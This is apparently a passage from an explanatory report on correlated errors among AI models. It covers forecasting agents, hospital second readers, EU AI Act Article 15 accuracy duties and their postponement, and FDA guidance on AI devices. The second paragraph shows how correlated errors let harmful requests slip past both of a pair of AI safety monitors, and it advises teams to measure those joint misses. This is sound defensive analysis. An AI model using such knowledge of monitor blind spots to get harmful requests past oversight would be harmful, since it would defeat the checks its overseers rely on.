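Ten agents built on the same model are therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones, and ten built on different models about 2.2.

The same correlations would greatly weaken a pair of safety monitors. If each monitor misses 20% of harmful requests, both would miss 4% of requests if their errors were independent, about 10% with a correlation of 0.40, and about 15% with a correlation of 0.68. Monitoring errors may not be correlated to the same degree as forecasting errors, so a safety team should count the harmful requests that both of its own monitors miss.

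Using different models needn't reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. A hospital could therefore use a narrower supervised model as its second reader, even if that model is no more accurate than the first. It should still check how often both models make the same errors, because models with different encoders can learn the same shortcut if they are trained on the same biased labels.

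### Legal requirements

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says that suppliers must state the system's accuracy, and the accuracy measures used, in the instructions for use. The article doesn't set a minimum score. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define accuracy or robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies shortcomings in these provisions.

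A supplier might therefore state an accuracy measured at the hospitals that provided its training data. That figure would be of limited use to a buyer unless the supplier also gave the mix of patients, the scanners and the results at outside hospitals. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist is more specific than the law and calls for documented error rates and limits, and for reports of tests under difficult conditions.

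These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the law firm Freshfields, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Freshfields also notes that the technical standards that suppliers need to show compliance would not be ready by the original date.

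In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many diagnostic classifiers as medical devices. Under its December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans, manufacturers can get specific updates approved in advance by describing each change, how they will test it and what risks it could bring. This matters for products built on foundation models, whose encoders may change often. In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, recommending that manufacturers report performance for relevant subgroups and plan how to monitor a device in use.
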